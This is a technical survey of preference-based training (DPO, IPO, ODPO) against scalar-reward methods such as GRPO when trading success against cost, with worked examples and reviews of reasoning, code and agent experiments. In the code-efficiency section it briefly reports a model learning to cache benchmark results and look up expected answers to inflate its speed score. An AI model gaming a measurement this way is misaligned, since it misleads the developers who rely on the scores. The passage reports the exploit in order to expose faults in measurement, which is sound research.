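A run's win rate depends on which runs it is compared with. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that IPO keeps the runs in the right order under any sampling distribution if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that they don't weaken as runs get further apart in the ranking. A fixed rule that ranks every pair without cycles meets this condition. Runs are ordered here by how much their probability changes relative to the reference policy. The sizes of the gaps between them can still depend on the sampling distribution.

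For a fixed rule, the gap in win rate between two neighbours in the ranking is half their combined share of the samples. Both beat everything ranked below them and lose to everything ranked above them, so their win rates differ only because of comparisons with themselves and each other. The last column of the table gives the λ at which a weighted sum of success and cost has the same ratio between the first two gaps.

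| Sampled runs | Gap from B to A | Gap from C to B | Gap from D to C | Equivalent λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% each of A and B, 40% each of C and D | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.045 |
| 25% each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.077 |
| 40% each of A and B, 10% each of C and D | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.093 |

The rule is the same in all three rows, but the equivalent λ doubles as the success rate rises from 20% to 80%. In the top row, the largest gap is between the two failures, so training pushes a weak agent most strongly to fail after fewer calls.

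Adding runs can have an even larger effect. Suppose the agent also succeeds with 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 calls, and all nine runs are equally common. The gap from B to A is now 0.67, because five other successes lie between them, while the gap from C to B is 0.11. Saving six calls therefore counts six times as much as succeeding, which corresponds to a λ of 0.125.

The policy's dependence on sampling can compound when training proceeds in rounds. Chen and colleagues prove that, for certain kinds of preference, sampling more of the highly ranked runs widens the gaps among them. If each round's policy supplies the samples and serves as the reference policy for the next round, the policy can collapse onto a few runs, or oscillate if preferences are cyclic. They find similar behaviour for DPO and identify settings under which the rounds converge. The dependence on sampling can disappear when labels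 follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but labels from a fixed rule don't follow it for any finite scores.

### The share of success pairs as a hidden λ

The sizes of the gaps matter more when the policy has to behave the same way across many tasks that it can't tell apart in advance. If it could learn each task separately, enough training would make A the most likely choice anyway.

Suppose an agent can work quickly, with 2 calls, or thoroughly, with 8. The thorough approach always succeeds, and the quick one succeeds on 60% of tasks. The success-first rule then ranks the thorough run higher on 40% of tasks, because the quick one failed, and the quick run higher on the other 60%, because it used fewer calls. For the policy, these labels conflict, so DPO has a finite best fit, at σ(z) = 0.4. From an even split at β = 0.1, the probability of working thoroughly falls to 1.7%, and the success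 rate drops from 80% to about 61%, even though every label followed the success-first rule.

The weighted sum favours the thorough approach when 0.4 > 6λ, which holds at λ = 0.05. Which approach DPO favours depends instead on which kind of pair is more common. If s is the share of tasks on which only the thorough approach works, DPO favours the thorough approach when s is above one half, the same threshold a weighted sum would have at λ = 1/12.

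The developer can move this threshold by counting each pair of a success and a failure k times. DPO then favours the thorough approach when ks is greater than 1 − s, which corresponds to

λ = 1 / ((1 + k) × extra calls).

To get λ = 0.05 when the runs differ by six calls, k should be about 2.3. But the pairs don't record how many calls the quick run saved, so the same k corresponds to λ = 0.15 on tasks where the runs differ by two calls. Dropping near-ties or capping the number of pairs per task also changes k, usually unintentionally.

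### When the policy can't fit every comparison

The quick and thorough approaches are a simple case of a more general problem. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, a model with a limited number of parameters can express only some implicit rewards. DPO finds the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data. These weights don't affect the optimum if the model can express the true reward, but otherwise they can determine which response ranks highest.

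The earlier experiment with unequal numbers of comparisons is based on the paper's example of three actions with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1 respectively, and θ starts at zero. Raising θ makes the middling action more probable and the best one less probable. Comparisons between the middling and worst actions push θ up, while comparisons that involve the best action push it down. If each of the other two pairs is compared five times, θ rises on average once the middling and worst actions are compared at least 19 times. The average reward then falls below its starting value, even if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Training directly on the rewards would lower θ however many times each pair was compared. For an agent, θ could be a general tendency to stop early, which helps it favor A over B and C over D but makes it less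 likely to favor B over C.

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds a learned number to the implicit reward of each run in the data. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent, and a penalty keeps them from replacing changes that training should make to the policy. In tests that didn't involve a cost, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with AuxDPO on general chat preferences correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 25.4% before training.

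Pair selection matters even when the model can express the true reward, because data are finite. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves that the same function of the chosen pairs controls both DPO's guaranteed accuracy and the best accuracy any estimator could reach. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) finds that learning efficiency depends on the margins between responses and on how well the comparisons connect them. For example, if a dataset contains only A over B and C over D, no comparison links the successes to the failures, so the data don't determine the gap between them.

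### Reward-based training or DPO

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with the older two-stage method, which uses a separate reward model. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data and perfect optimization, how the two methods compare depends on what the reward model and the policy can express.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy model can express the best policy | Which method does better |
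| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | equal |
| yes | no | two-stage training, or equal |
| no | yes | DPO, or equal |
| no | no | either one |

When a program measures success and cost, the developer can choose λ and calculate the exact reward, so only the top two rows apply. DPO has no advantage in either row, and sampling new pairs during training doesn't close the gap in the second.

To study learning from limited data, Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. From n pairs, a reward model can reach an error of about √(k log d / n), while DPO's error is at least about d/n because the policy has to learn a more complicated function. Ignoring constants, this comparison favors the reward model only when n is below d²/(k log d), though a slower way of fitting the reward model removes this restriction. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2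 model and 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, reward models also made better use of the data. Counting tool calls requires no preference pairs.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods have the same goal only if the reference policy doesn't favour the rejected run too strongly. For B over C at λ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the limit is reached when C is e^6.5, or about 665, times as probable as B under the reference policy. Beyond that, the penalized reward objective leaves C more probable than B, because the penalty for moving further from the reference policy would exceed the gain in reward. DPO on a fixed label keeps raising B's probability relative to C's. The condition seems to matter mainly for fixed labels, since Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods share an optimum whenever the Bradley-Terry fit is finite.

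*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that DPO's loss also has solutions that the penalized reward objective lacks, such as policies that put most of their probability on runs outside the pairs. The overview also reports that, in a comparison on chat data, GPT-4 preferred a PPO-trained model's responses in 42% of cases and a DPO-trained model's in 30%, with ties in the other 28%.

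All this theory assumes that training finds the optimum. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, found that two-stage training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model fell well short of what its objective should have allowed. Replacing the learned reward model with a perfect judge didn't help. Across their settings, the reduction in training loss predicted the result better than β or the method of estimating preferences did. So a reward that expresses the right trade-off is of limited use if policy-gradient training can't optimize it reliably.

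### Win rate as the quantity to optimize

Zhang and Ranganath also argue that win rate is the only sound way to evaluate a model from preference data alone. They require an evaluation to give a higher value to a response that is more likely to win, and to weight each response by how often the model produces it. They prove that only win rates, including versions that apply an increasing function to each probability of winning, meet both conditions.

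DPO's loss can improve while the win rate gets worse, for example when the model shifts probability to failures outside the data. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing among saved versions of a DPO model by win rate instead of by loss.

This argument is weaker than it looks for success and cost, because the developer can measure both directly. Against the four runs sampled equally often, the earlier mixture of 60% A and 40% C has a win rate of 0.675. A policy that always produces B never fails, but its win rate is only 0.625. It seems better to choose among saved models by their measured success rates and mean costs, and to use win rates for qualities that only a judge can compare.

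### Losses that restore the size of the difference

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put some of the missing information back into the loss. Their method, ODPO, uses

−log σ(z − Δ), where Δ = α × f(score of the chosen run − score of the rejected run).

Here f is an increasing function and α sets the strength of the offset. At α = 0 the method is ordinary DPO. Suppose f leaves the difference unchanged, the score is the weighted sum at λ = 0.05, and α = 1. The offsets are then 0.30 for A over B and 0.65 for B over C, so the initial weights on these pairs are 0.57 and 0.66 instead of 0.5.

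The best-fitting gaps are still infinite with the offset, because −log σ(z − Δ) also keeps falling as z grows. The offset only delays the point at which a pair has little effect on training. If training stops when the weight on each pair has fallen to 0.1, and the pairs don't affect one another, the margins are 2.5 for A over B and 2.8 for B over C. At α = 10 they are 5.2 and 8.7, and their ratio is much closer to that of the reward differences. The trade-off therefore depends on both α and when training stops.

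Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, which they scored with a sentiment classifier. They compared models on average reward and distance from the reference policy. With 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs, ODPO accounted for 100%, 66% and 100% of the models on the Pareto front. On a similar task of avoiding toxic text, its share was 100% with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs but 57% with 10,000. These results suggest that the size of the score difference between two responses is useful information, at least when the scores are reliable.

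*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) combines rankings with differences in ratings. One of its two methods can use ratings and rankings from separate datasets without first estimating the missing ratings. This could suit a developer who has measured costs for some runs and only human comparisons for others.

A squared loss restores the differences completely:

(β × (u(x) − u(y)) − (R(x) − R(y)))².

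If the model can express the best policy and the pairs cover and connect all the runs, minimizing the loss gives the policy that maximizes the penalized reward. The gaps are finite, and the mix of pairs no longer affects the optimum. Shi and colleagues used a loss of this form, with fresh samples from the current policy, as a more stable substitute for PPO.

Pairs still make Z cancel and allow training on stored runs, but the developer again has to choose a scalar utility that gives every run a number, and therefore a λ. The score also becomes sensitive again to extreme costs, such as a failure after 600 calls, unless the developer caps them.

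## Experiments that trade success against cost

None of the experiments below compares preference pairs with a scalar reward on the same runs and with the same compute, so none settles which trains the better trade-off. Switching from pairs to a scalar reward usually also changes the loss function and the source of the runs, since DPO mostly learns from runs stored before training while GRPO samples fresh runs throughout. A developer can separate these choices by building pairs from fresh runs, as iterated DPO does, or by fitting a scalar reward to stored runs with a squared loss. Earlier comparisons of DPO with PPO used chat data and did not measure cost. The *GDPO* and *LEAD* experiments compared scalar rewards with one another, and *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* compared ways of building pairs.

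### Shorter reasoning

The technical report *Kimi k1.5* (2025) compares four ways to shorten the answers of a model that reasons at length: averaging its weights with those of a model that reasons briefly, fine-tuning on the shortest correct answer out of eight samples, DPO, and reinforcement learning with a length penalty.

For DPO, the chosen answer was the shortest correct one. The rejected answers were wrong answers longer than the chosen one and correct answers at least 1.5 times its length. On the four runs, this rule produces the pairs A over B and A over D but not A over C, because C failed at a lower cost than A. As under Pareto dominance, the chosen answer is always the shorter one, so a model could fit every pair just by writing less.

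The reinforcement learning used a scalar reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus a weighted length bonus of

0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length).

The shortest and longest lengths come from the sampled answers to the same problem. A wrong answer's bonus can't exceed zero, so it gains nothing by being short. A correct answer's bonus is at least −0.5, so every correct answer outscores every wrong one if the weight on the bonus is below 2.

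Reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy for the number of tokens used. The model shortened this way solved 60.8% of the AIME 2024 problems with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the full k1.5 model, which reasons for longer, solved 77.5%. *Kimi k1.5* shows DPO's results only as points on a graph.

The scalar reward may not be the reason. Reinforcement learning also trained on fresh answers with a much lower length limit, and its reward didn't have the weakness of the pair rule. The two losses are also related, because the Kimi Team's method and DPO start from the same formula for the best policy. DPO cancels Z by comparing two runs, while the Kimi Team's method estimates the term that contains Z from the average reward of several sampled answers, then fits each answer's implicit reward to its scalar reward with a squared loss.

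Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, kept more constant, because they compared several pair rules under the same loss. Their own rule starts by giving each problem a token budget:

budget = p × mean length of the correct answers + (1 − p) × maximum length,

where p is the share of sampled answers that are correct. Suppose the maximum is 4,096 tokens and correct answers average 1,000. The budget is then about 1,310 tokens for a problem that the model solves 90% of the time and about 3,320 for one that it solves 25% of the time.

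Next, they score each answer using x = (length − budget) / budget. A correct answer scores 0.5 − 0.5x, with a minimum of 0.1. A wrong answer scores 0.9x − 0.1, with a maximum of −0.1. A correct answer of 2,000 tokens therefore scores 0.24 on the easier problem and 0.70 on the harder one. Among wrong answers, longer ones score higher until they reach the budget, whereas the success-first rule ranks shorter failures higher.

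The pairs come from these scores, so someone still had to choose a scalar. Shen and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each problem in a training set. They kept at most one pair of correct answers and one pair of wrong answers per problem, then trained on the resulting pairs, about 10,000 in total, with SimPO. The table shows how a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did with different ways of ranking the answers.

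| Ranking used to build the pairs | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model before this training | 94.4% | 3,782 | 73.3% | 10,955 |
| Shortest correct over longest correct | 89.0% | 1,107 | 36.7% | 2,580 |
| Kimi k1.5's length reward | 90.6% | 1,190 | 43.3% | 2,748 |
| A cosine-shaped length reward | 94.2% | 2,325 | 63.3% | 7,379 |
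| DAST's budget score | 95.8% | 2,044 | 76.7% | 7,023 |

Accuracy on AIME ranges from 36.7% to 76.7% depending only on how the developer builds the pairs. That difference is 12 of the 30 problems, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. DAST beats the original model by a single problem. It also has a slight advantage on MATH-500, because Shen and colleagues tuned its near-tie filter on 100 of the same 500 problems.

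The reported average saving of more than 30% of tokens holds only for the larger model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average saving over the three benchmarks was about 7%. The savings depend on difficulty, as intended. On MATH-500, the larger model's answers became 58.5% shorter on the easiest problems and 40.8% shorter on the hardest.

An experiment with the smaller model shows how much the mix of pairs matters. On MATH-500, it started at 93.2% accuracy with 4,039 tokens.

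| Pairs used in training | Accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two correct answers, and two wrong answers | 93.6% | 3,309 |
| Two correct answers only | 90.0% | 1,625 |
| Two wrong answers only | 94.6% | 4,759 |
| Both kinds, plus correct over wrong | 93.2% | 3,296 |

Pairs of two wrong answers made up only 9% of the data, but leaving them out halved the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Adding pairs of one correct and one wrong answer changed almost nothing. This is surprising because only those pairs directly reward success, and Shen and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning on fresh samples, which they didn't test, might do better than their stored pairs.

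Other papers report results without such a comparison. *Think Less, Achieve More* (Griggs, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used preference optimization to shorten the answers of Sky-T1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The complete training recipe cost $275 on eight GPUs. NovaSky, the team that built the model, reports in its model card that the average response to hard programming problems became 57% shorter while accuracy stayed at 17.9%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, responses became 39% shorter and accuracy fell from 56.8% to 56.6%. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (An and colleagues) used pairs of better and worse reasoning paths for training. Token use fell from about 5,000 to 3,000, and accuracy rose by up to 12%.

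Training on stored preference pairs can remove much of a reasoning model's cost with little or no loss of accuracy, at least when the rule for choosing pairs is good. These studies can't show whether a scalar reward would have removed more.

### Code that must be correct and fast

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs that pass their tests and execute few CPU instructions. In their DPO pairs, correct programs are preferred to incorrect ones, and faster correct programs to slower correct ones.

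Their scalar reward is 0 for a program that fails a test, 1 for the slowest correct program in the group and up to 2 for the fastest. Both signals therefore rank correct programs above failing ones, and faster correct programs above slower ones. They trained on this reward with GRPO and with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a policy-gradient method that subtracts the average reward of the other runs in the group from each run's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

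The table gives results on two benchmarks. The speed scores compare a program with other solutions to the same problem, and higher is faster.

| Training | EvalPerf correct | EvalPerf speed | Mercury correct | Mercury speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.5% | 77.6 | 77.2% | 74.8 |
| Supervised, on the fastest correct programs | 79.2% | 77.9 | 83.2% | 66.4 |
| DPO, correctness pairs only | 87.2% | 84.6 | 87.1% | 71.5 |
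| DPO, half correctness and half speed pairs | 81.9% | 87.6 | 85.5% | 72.2 |
| DPO, speed pairs only | 74.7% | 84.8 | 77.3% | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 81.4% | 84.0 | 87.5% | 79.2 |
| RLOO | 82.5% | 82.0 | 89.9% | 76.0 |
| DPO, then RLOO | 84.3% | 88.8 | 90.8% | 79.0 |

On EvalPerf, DPO with correctness pairs alone beat GRPO and RLOO on both measures. On Mercury, which has harder problems, GRPO and RLOO beat all three DPO models on both measures, and the DPO models wrote slower programs than the model they were trained from.

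Feng and colleagues attribute this to the stored programs. The original model's programs were correct 81% of the time on the easier training problems but only 63% of the time on the harder ones, and the correct programs for hard problems were probably often naive and slow. Preference pairs can't favor a fast algorithm if none of the sampled programs uses it.

However, the methods used different amounts of data. DPO's 50,000 pairs came from 100 programs per problem, while the policy-gradient methods sampled 64 programs per problem in each of 30 episodes. If an episode is one pass over the problems, that makes 1,920 programs per problem, about 19 times as many. GRPO also measured speed on inputs designed to separate fast algorithms from slow ones. Without those inputs, its speed score on Mercury fell from 79.2 to 76.9 and its correctness rose from 87.5% to 90.7%.

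The size of DPO's disadvantage is also uncertain. In their final comparison, Feng and colleagues include a DPO model that scored 76.7 for speed on Mercury, slightly above RLOO's 76.0, but they don't explain how its training differed. The DPO model's correctness, 84.4%, was still well below RLOO's 89.9%.

The results for the three mixes of pairs confirm that the mix acts as a hidden λ. Training on a larger share of speed pairs produced fewer correct programs on both benchmarks. Training on speed pairs alone reduced correctness on EvalPerf to below its starting level, and produced slower programs than the even mix did. A developer who wants fast programs therefore still needs pairs that reward correctness.

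The difference between GRPO and RLOO supports the earlier point that dividing advantages by the standard deviation makes even tiny differences in cost count as much as large ones. On both benchmarks, GRPO produced faster programs and RLOO produced more correct ones. GRPO's correctness also declined later in training. When Feng and colleagues rounded the measurements to remove tiny differences, GRPO kept its correctness about as well as RLOO. These results are stronger evidence for leaving advantages undivided than the failed tool-calling experiment was against it.

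Training on fresh programs also exposed faults in the measurement. The test script ran each program several times to get a stable result, and the model learned to add a cache that stored the answer from the first run. It also wrote programs that looked up the expected answers in a table. Stored pairs can contain such programs too, but a developer can inspect the pairs before training, and the model can't develop new exploits in response to the score.

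Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, report a clearer advantage for GRPO. They trained models to improve a program over repeated rounds, using measurements of its time and memory. Supervised training and DPO helped in the first few rounds and then levelled off, with DPO consistently ahead. The GRPO model kept improving, with its share of correct programs rising from 47% to 62% and its chance of beating human submissions on a combined measure of time and memory rising from 31% to 45%.

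In this comparison, even more factors differ at once. For DPO, Du and colleagues drew three existing solutions to a task at random, put the one with the middle efficiency in the prompt, and labelled the most efficient as preferred to the least efficient. Their 90,864 pairs ranked programs by efficiency, while the GRPO reward also directly rewarded correctness. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, DPO did badly on correctness when trained only on speed pairs. The GRPO model also learned to reason before writing code, from about 2,000 examples by a stronger model, whereas DPO started from the supervised model. Any of these differences could explain why DPO levelled off.

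DPO has done better against supervised training. *Code-Optimise* (2024), an early study, paired a model's own programs, quick with slow and passing with failing. DPO produced more correct programs than supervised training on two benchmarks, and its best models cut the median program length by up to 48% on one and 23% on the other. Supervised training generally made programs slower. Feng and colleagues found the same on Mercury, where it raised correctness but lowered the speed score from 74.8 to 66.4.

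This is probably because supervised training learns only from the runs it imitates, while DPO and policy gradients also make bad runs less probable. The Kimi Team tested this separately by comparing its reinforcement learning with a method that repeatedly imitates the best sampled answers. It found that penalizing wrong answers let the model learn from fewer samples.

*SkelDPO* (2026) measures correctness and runtime in much the same way as earlier work, but it concentrates the DPO loss on a program's skeleton, the fragments that matter most for its speed. It also discards any problem with fewer than 10 correct solutions or fewer than 5 slow ones. This makes the pairs more reliable, but it probably removes many of the hard problems on which training on stored pairs already works worst.

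### Agents that call tools

None of the agent studies includes the number of tool calls in its preference pairs, so they provide more evidence about the cost of training than about the cost of a run.

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer difficult questions by searching the web. They first fine-tuned it on 33,000 successful runs. The fine-tuned model then produced several runs per task, and another language model scored each run for logic, factual correctness and overall quality. They paired each of the two best runs with each of the two worst, giving up to four preference pairs per task and about 21,000 in all.

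DPO on these pairs raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points. On GAIA, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.5%. The resulting agent, OffSeeker, beat WebExplorer-8B, which was trained with online reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks and lost on the other three. The largest gap was on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard Chinese search questions, where WebExplorer scored 31.8% and OffSeeker 26.6%.

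The two agents learned from different data, so comparing each model with its own supervised starting point is more informative. The benefit of online reinforcement learning varies widely in the figures that Zhou and colleagues collected for other agents. DeepDive-9B's accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH fell slightly, from 15.7% to 15.1%. The accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3% to 44.1%, far more than OffSeeker's gain of 2.4 points from DPO. Model size and training data differ here too, but the result suggests that stored pairs don't always capture what an agent could learn from fresh runs.

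Fresh runs are expensive for a search agent. In a trial by Zhou and colleagues, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs, or 17 to 25 hours in total, and that GPU time probably cost more than the searches.

Zhou and colleagues report a search cost of zero for their own training, but this leaves out the cost of collecting the runs for the preference pairs. Each GRPO step used 128 tasks with 8 runs each, so the 50 steps took 51,200 runs at about 0.7 cents per run. With at most four pairs per task, 21,000 pairs require at least 5,250 tasks and 21,000 runs, which would cost about $140 at the same price. DPO still saves money, but less than a search cost of zero would mean. The saving grows if the developer trains several times on the same pairs, for example to try different values of β, because each new GRPO experiment would need new searches.

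*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) avoids most of the sampling. It starts with complete runs by an expert, such as a stronger model. At each step, the student model proposes four next actions. The expert's action becomes the chosen action, and the most probable proposal that differs from it becomes the rejected one. The student doesn't execute its proposals, so it never has to finish a run.

Their main comparison with GRPO used τ-bench retail, where an agent serves simulated customers. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs.

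| Model size | Supervised training | DPO on whole runs | GRPO | Agentic-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 18.0% | 28.5% | 32.1% | 35.2% |
| 4 billion | 20.4% | 32.6% | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| 9 billion | 21.7% | 20.9% | 40.0% | 41.4% |

At 9 billion parameters, the difference between GRPO and Agentic-DPO is well within the variation between training runs. But a step of Agentic-DPO took 1.6 times as long as a step of supervised training, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long, or about 8.5 times as long as an Agentic-DPO step. Total training time also depends on how many steps each method needs.

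This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using pairs instead of a scalar reward. Agentic-DPO gets the expert's answer at every step during preference training, which is much more information than a success or failure at the end of a run. GRPO used groups of only four runs, and on another benchmark, StableToolBench, Chen and Yuille found that in many groups all the runs had the same result and so gave no training signal. Agentic-DPO also rewrites each example in several formats. Without this rewriting, the 2-billion-parameter model still beat GRPO on StableToolBench's standard questions (88.0% to 85.0%) but did worse than GRPO on altered versions of them (76.6% to 79.8%).

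DPO on whole runs averaged a 20.9% success rate at 9 billion parameters, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points between training runs. Comparing single actions from the same state instead, together with the other changes, doubled the success rate.

A developer could make Agentic-DPO account for cost by choosing expert runs with few tool calls. Each time the student proposed an unnecessary search, the preference pair would discourage it. But the method treats any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake, even a valid shortcut, so the student probably can't learn to use fewer calls than the expert. It also can't learn from situations that never occur in the expert's runs, as Chen and Yuille acknowledge.

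*When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs from fresh runs instead. The student, a 3-billion-parameter model, works through a series of web tasks. When it fails a task, GPT-4o may be called to attempt the same one. If GPT-4o succeeds, its run and the student's failure form a pair, and the student trains on that pair before the next task. The costs are the calls to GPT-4o and the compute for training.

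To reduce teacher calls, the method uses results from similar earlier tasks to skip tasks that GPT-4o would probably also fail. To reduce compute, it keeps only a few turns from each run. From the teacher's run, it keeps the actions to which the student assigns the lowest probability, and from the student's run, the mistakes that the student is most likely to repeat. The table shows the combined effect of both measures, averaged over repeated runs. MiniWoB had 125 tasks and TimeWarp had 150.

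| Benchmark and loss | Tasks solved | Teacher calls | Training compute (petaFLOPs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniWoB, DPO | 37.5 → 40.5 | 87 → 65 | 16.7 → 8.5 |
| MiniWoB, SimPO | 44.5 → 40.5 | 76.5 → 63.5 | 10.9 → 5.9 |
| TimeWarp, DPO | 41 → 39 | 105 → 76.5 | 60.3 → 20.4 |
| TimeWarp, SimPO | 50 → 46 | 97.5 → 77 | 38.0 → 19.9 |

On average, teacher calls fell by 22.6% and training compute by 52.1%. Zhang and colleagues call the success rates comparable, but with SimPO the student solved four fewer tasks on each benchmark, or 8% to 9% of those it had solved before. Whether this is a good trade depends on the price of a teacher call, so the developer again has to decide how many teacher calls a solved task is worth.

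The experiments compared preference training with supervised training on the teacher's successful runs, but not with training on a scalar reward. After supervised training, the student solved 29 tasks on MiniWoB, one fewer than before training, and 17 on TimeWarp, three more than before. Adding the student's failures as rejected runs and training with DPO raised these numbers to 37.5 and 41. The student had already produced those failures when it attempted the tasks, so they required no extra runs.

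### When stored pairs are enough

Stored pairs have worked best where the original model already produced the kind of run the developer wanted. A reasoning model that solves a problem usually solves it at several lengths, so a batch of samples is likely to include a short correct answer. The easier programming problems are similar. On Mercury, the runs the developer wanted were rare, and policy gradients on fresh runs did better than stored pairs.

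Some of that advantage may come from drawing more samples. Suppose a model uses the fast algorithm in 0.1% of its programs for each problem. A batch of 100 samples would then include the fast algorithm for about 10% of problems, while a batch of 1,920 would include it for about 85%. A developer could store 1,920 programs per problem and build preference pairs from them, but Feng and colleagues didn't try this.

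Fresh sampling also helps because training changes what the model produces. If early training raises the share of fast programs from 0.1% to 1%, the next 100 samples contain at least one for 63% of problems. A developer can get this benefit without a scalar reward. In Pang and colleagues' experiment with iterated DPO, a second round with new pairs helped more than doubling the number of pairs in a single round did. Zhang and colleagues' web agent also learned from new pairs throughout training. So when GRPO beats DPO on stored pairs, a developer may do better to sample new pairs than to stop using pairs.

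Whether fresh sampling is justified also depends on what each run involves. It is often practical when it requires checking a mathematics answer or running a short program, but much harder to justify when every run takes many web searches, a conversation with a customer or irreversible actions. For such agents, Chen and Yuille's results suggest that good expert runs can replace much of the fresh sampling, as long as they cover the situations the agent will meet.

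Feng and colleagues got their best overall results by training first with DPO, using only 10% speed pairs, and then with RLOO. This improved both correctness and speed on both benchmarks compared with RLOO alone, though the combined method also had more training. The result supports using stored pairs to make the model reliable before training it on fresh runs. Testing whether the second stage needs a scalar reward would require training two copies of the same DPO model on the same fresh programs, one using the programs' scores and the other using pairs ranked by those scores.
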